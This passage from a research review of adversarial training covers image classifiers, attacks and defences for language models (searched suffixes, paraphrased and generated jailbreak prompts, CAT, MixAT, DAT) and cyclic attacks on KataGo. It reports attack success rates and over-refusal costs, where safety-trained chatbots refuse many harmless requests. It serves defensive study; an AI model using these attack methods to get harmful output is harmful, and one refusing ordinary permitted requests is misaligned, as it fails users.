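The differences between repairs also shrink under stronger attacks. Ghamizi and colleagues fine-tuned the undefended CIFAR-10 network without full adversarial training, producing seven versions with accuracies between 1.2% and 4.7% under AutoAttack. One version, which had PGD examples in place of half of its training images, scored 3.1%. The differences between Dong and colleagues' four undefended ImageNet networks also almost vanished under a ten-step attack.

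### Why some gaps widen

Gradient masking is the best explanation for the largest changes. Liu and colleagues tested this indirectly by reversing the starting directions their attack had learned. Reversing them changed robust accuracy by at most 0.5 points on seven defences, but by 2.6 to 17.1 points on Feature Scatter, sensible adversarial learning, adversarial interpolation and manifold regularisation. These four are among the five defences that lost the most when the attack improved.

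The budget stayed the same, so the adversarial examples were always within it, but the gradients led to them only from some starting points. On most networks, the successful directions lowered the true class's logit and raised the wrong class's. Unusually, they raised both on Feature Scatter, and on manifold regularisation they raised the true class's logit and lowered the wrong class's. The paper suggests gradient masking as the reason.

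Overfitting to the attack used in retraining is partly an alternative explanation to masking and partly a cause of it. Yang and colleagues describe the common expectation that a retrained network mainly resists that attack. A network can do this by making the attack's gradients useless, as FGSM-trained networks often do. But overfitting doesn't determine which of two methods will lose more under a stronger attack. On the undefended network, ordinary adversarial fine-tuning and fine-tuning guided by neuron coverage both trained on PGD examples. The first lost 48.4 points between PGD and AutoAttack and the second lost 45.0, so the gap between them narrowed.

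When repairs are built from stored examples, rerunning the original attack can be enough to create a gap between repair methods, as it was for the weight edits in the previous section. A study that compares FGSM with AutoAttack therefore can't show whether iterative examples are easier to memorise unless it also reruns the attack that produced the stored examples.

Unequal training is a better explanation for gaps that exist under every attack. If a larger network or more data makes one method more robust, its lead should appear under any sound test. In the study by Ghamizi and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning used the full training set, while the versions guided by selection measures replaced half of it with chosen inputs. This difference could account for much of the lead, but it would not explain why the lead changed from one attack to another. Of the nine papers in their survey that involved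 retraining networks, seven included no check of whether extra training alone would explain the improvement.

Longer training can still distort a comparison between attacks, because it may improve resistance only to the weaker ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, recipes with 100, 300 and 600 epochs scored 0.32, 0.41 and 0.47 under FGSM and PGD, but all three scored 0.05 under AutoAttack.

Reusing test images is a more serious problem, because a stronger attack can't correct for it. You et al. note that some repair papers used part of the test set to repair the network. Ghamizi et al. measured the effect by testing repaired networks both on the images their retraining examples came from and on separate images. Under AutoAttack, the 28-layer Gowal network repaired with DeepGini had 96.2% accuracy on the reused images and 57.6% on the separate ones.

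## Does the same pattern appear in language models and game-playing systems?

Language models and Go programs show part of the same pattern. Like image classifiers, they usually resist the attack they were trained against but often fail against a different one. In the most direct comparison of strong and weak training examples for a language model, the strong examples gave twice as much robustness. Differences between defences can also grow sharply under a new attack. But text has no equivalent of a fixed perturbation budget, so it is harder to tell whether the new attack is stronger or just different.

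### What changes when the input is text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes its output from these embeddings. An attacker can take the gradient with respect to an embedding, but a small step along it usually ends at a point that matches no token. To produce real text, the attacker has to search among whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, far too many to try.

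No small norm captures "almost the same text" either. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. *TextFooler*, an attack on text classifiers from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), replaces important words with synonyms and uses a second model to check that the text stays similar enough to the original. The researchers tested it on BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. BERT's accuracy under attack was 11.5% with the similarity check and 6.2% without it, so the attack's "budget" depended partly on the second model's similarity scores. When people labelled 100 reviews altered to attack a different network, their labels matched the originals 92% of the time. Some of the attack's successes may therefore have been reviews whose meaning had changed.

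*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chatbot should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, whereas an image classifier should keep the same label when the image changes slightly. An attacker therefore doesn't have to stay close to any original prompt, and testers need a way to judge whether an answer is harmful. Hu and colleagues used an automatic judge that scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted a score above 0.5 as a successful attack.

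A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score on this test. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, often with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that safety-trained models tend to refuse. XSTest scores depend on the set-up. Two papers discussed below report scores of 66% and 98% for the same undefended model, Llama 3 8B, so their scores can't be compared directly.

### Early attempts with text classifiers

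The 2019 study also tried fixed augmentation. The researchers collected attacked training texts that fooled BERT, added them to the training data, retrained BERT from scratch and reran the attack. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on the film reviews, and from 4.0% to 8.3% on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The attack also had to change 21.0% of the words in each review to succeed, up from 16.7%, so accuracy alone slightly understates the benefit of retraining.

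*Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites the film-review result as a 7.2% decrease in attack success, but the figure is a gain of 7.2 percentage points in robust accuracy. If BERT's clean accuracy stayed at 86.0%, its level before retraining, the attack success rate fell from about 87% to 78%.

In their own experiment, the effect was even smaller. They added adversarial texts from two attacks to the training data of six networks and retrained until each network classified at least 90% of the added texts correctly. When they reran one of the attacks, its success rate was only 3.3 percentage points lower on average, yet the retrained networks correctly classified 51.9% of a stored collection of adversarial texts. Thakur and colleagues found a similar difference between stored and new adversarial images.

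Dong, Wang and colleagues proposed repairing the text instead of the network. Their method flags a text as suspicious if two networks' outputs for it differ too much. It then paraphrases the text many times, for example by translating it into another language and back, and takes a vote on the label. This gave the right label for 78.5% of the adversarial texts, but 21–26% of the texts it flagged were normal. The method also relies on the paraphrases keeping the original meaning.

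#### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training with people as the attackers. It built a classifier to filter the output of a story-writing model by detecting sentences in which someone was injured. An adversarial example was any description of an injury that the classifier accepted as safe, however different it was from other texts. Contractors looked for such examples with tools that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, and Redwood then trained the classifier on several thousand of them.

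After this training, contractors using the tools needed 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. Newer classifiers caught most of the examples that had fooled older ones, while older classifiers missed most of those aimed at newer ones. On ordinary story continuations, the estimated failure rate was 0.003% before adversarial training and 0.002% after, with a large margin of error. Failures were rare even at the start partly because Redwood had set the classifier to reject more than half of all continuations.

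The team later said that its first account had been too positive, given its somewhat weak results. That account estimated that finding a failure with the tools took about a thousandth of the effort needed with random sampling. But contractors deliberately looking for failures without the tools would also have done much better than random sampling. In a follow-up comparison, the tools only about doubled the speed at which contractors found mild failures. Adversarial training had therefore made the attackers' work harder by about as much as the tools made it easier.

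### Training chatbots on searched prompts or shifted embeddings

Adversarial training of a chatbot uses harmful requests x, each with a harmful answer y and a safe answer s, usually a refusal. It also uses ordinary requests with good answers, to preserve the model's abilities. The probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x is p(y | x).

The costly approach searches for actual token sequences. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024 as

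minimise over θ: − average of [ log p(s | x\*) + log(1 − p(y | x\*)) ] − average of log p(good answer | ordinary request)

Here x\* is the prompt, among those the attack may use, that makes the harmful answer most likely. This has the same min-max structure as Mądry and colleagues' formula, but the inner search is over text.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, is cheaper because it changes the embeddings directly:

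minimise over θ: − α · average of log [ p(s | E(x) + δ\*) / p(y | E(x) + δ\*) ] − average of log p(good answer | ordinary request)

E(x) stands for the embeddings of the request, and δ\* is the change that makes the harmful answer most likely when each token's embedding can move by at most ε in the L2 norm. The constant α sets the weight given to safety. PGD can find a good δ\* quickly, although the changed embeddings usually match no real text. Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes similar changes to the model's hidden activations.

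The two safety terms also behave differently once a harmful answer is unlikely. Lowering its probability from 0.1 to 0.05 improves the first term by only about 0.05, but the logarithm in the second by 0.69. The second term keeps rewarding reductions however small the probability already is.

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) compares training costs for Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. R2D2, Mazeika and colleagues' method of training on searched suffixes, took 16 hours on eight A100 processors and cost about $192. CAT took under seven hours on two A100s and cost about $20.

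Fu and Wang study why training on embedding changes that match no text should protect a model against real prompts, using a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper limit on its error under attack, and the limit falls as the training budget ε in the embedding space grows. The limit also depends on how much the embedding step stretches or shrinks its input. For instance, if the embedding step at most doubles the length of any change, a budget of 1 in the embedding space covers every input change of length up to 0.5. This argument fits small numerical changes better than prompts that replace or add whole tokens, so it explains only part of CAT's success on real language models.

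### Resistance to attacks outside the training data

Dékány and colleagues tested each version of Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests, so each request changes the attack success rate by 2.5 percentage points. The next table gives attack success rates, the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. "Any of seven" is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of seven tests, including the plain request, produced a harmful answer. All figures are percentages.

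| Training examples | Searched suffixes | Paraphrases | Any of seven | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 56.2 |
| Searched suffixes (R2D2) | 0.0 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 | 56.1 |
| Shifted embeddings (CAT) | 5.0 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 | 54.8 |
| Paraphrases | 55.0 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 | 56.4 |
| Paraphrases with shifted embeddings (MixAT) | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 | 55.8 |
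| MixAT with some searched suffixes | 2.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 | 55.9 |

Suffixes found by search and paraphrases were about equally successful against the undefended model. Training on either one stopped that attack almost completely, but the other still succeeded on more than half of the requests. The difference therefore comes from what the training examples covered, not from one attack being stronger. Training on both paraphrases and shifted embeddings worked much better than training on either alone, including against several attacks not used in training.

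Adding searched suffixes to this mixture reduced the number of requests that at least one attack could break from six to three out of 40, a difference too small to be sure of. Training on the same processor took 16 hours instead of about two, and the model answered fewer harmless requests.

Generating the adversarial examples only once, from the original model, reduced robustness, as it does with images. On Zephyr-7B, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% (the first figure is 15% in the main results). On Llama 3 8B, it rose from 25% to 52.5%.

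MMLU scores hardly changed for most versions, so a knowledge test alone would not have revealed the main drawback of training. After R2D2 training, Zephyr answered only a third of the harmless requests. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT lowered the MMLU score only from 77.7% to 75.6%, but it lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 99.2% to 40.4% and the score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, from 85.3 to 62.3.

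LAT was harder to tune. One version trained by Dékány and colleagues kept Zephyr helpful, but the attacks still succeeded on 97.5% of requests. Another lowered this to 52.5%, but its MMLU score dropped to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. A LAT version of Llama 3 8B released by others did better. The attacks succeeded on 40% of requests, and the model scored 58.3% on MMLU.

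### A new attack and a large gap

Researchers have repeatedly got past published defences with prompts unlike those in the training data. Hu and colleagues argue that such failures happen because the training prompts cover too little of natural language. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a second language model to generate many varied prompts that fit a given harmful answer. It keeps the most effective ones and trains on them with shifted embeddings. The table shows percentages for Llama 3 8B, with attack success measured on 100 harmful requests:

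| Training method | Searched suffixes | Generated prompts | Any of five attacks | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| CAT | 4 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| LAT | 9 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| MixAT with searched suffixes | 4 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| DAT | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |

The four defended models are within five percentage points of one another under searched suffixes, but up to 62 points apart under generated prompts. DAT moves from four points behind CAT to 56 ahead. Only DAT had trained on prompts from the same kind of generator, which weakens the evidence that stronger attacks widen the gap between defences. Without DAT, the gap grows from 5 to 17 points.

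The other attacks are a fairer test of how well DAT generalises, and under them it has no clear advantage over CAT or MixAT. Training on generated prompts without shifting the embeddings didn't generalise well either. Generated prompts then succeeded on 23% of requests, but another attack still succeeded on 88%.

Hu and colleagues also used DAT to compare strong and weak training examples directly. For each harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts and trained one model on the 16 most effective and another on the 16 least effective. At similar levels of helpfulness, the model trained on the most effective prompts resisted 78% of the generated prompts in the test, while the other resisted 39%. A model trained on just one effective prompt per behaviour resisted 46%.

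This result goes against the argument that networks overfit more to stronger examples. But the weakest prompts had failed to get harmful answers even from the undefended model, so they gave it few mistakes to learn from. The test also used the same kind of attack as the training, so it doesn't show whether the stronger prompts would give better protection against other attacks. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and none tested the leading systems of 2026.

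### Go programs and the cyclic attack

Attacks are easier to judge in Go than in text, because the rules define which moves the attacker may make and the final score shows who won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a strategy that reliably beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. One of the researchers learned to win this way without a computer's help. The attacking program loses to human amateurs.

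The researchers found the strategy by training a second program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. This program could obtain the output of KataGo's network for any position but could not see the weights or gradients. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used the same method to test two forms of adversarial training.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's training games from positions based on the cyclic attack. The resulting program no longer lost to the original attacker.

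Tseng and colleagues carried out nine rounds of the second form themselves. In each round, they trained KataGo on a mixture of ordinary games and games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker further against the new KataGo. With enough search, each new version beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games.

New attackers still beat both defended programs. "Visits" in the table measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with that used to train KataGo.

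| KataGo version | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| No defence, 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
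| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | Another cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |

The gift attack exposed a new kind of mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other attacks all used rings that differed in size or in the stones inside them. A human amateur who knows the trick can defend against all the ring attacks in much the same way, but training KataGo on one did not reliably protect it against the next.

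Adversarial training made some attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the last row won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and further training stopped helping. But the attacker that beat the May 2024 version started from an older attacker and needed only 293 more GPU-days of training, compared with 41,511 for KataGo's whole training.

Nine rounds of adversarial training also seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The original version won 66% of games against the final defended one when both used 4,096 visits.

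Changing the network's design did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, and a cyclic attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. They think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might still work, since KataGo can learn to resist any fixed attack with fairly little computation. The obstacle is finding the attacks, which over their nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.
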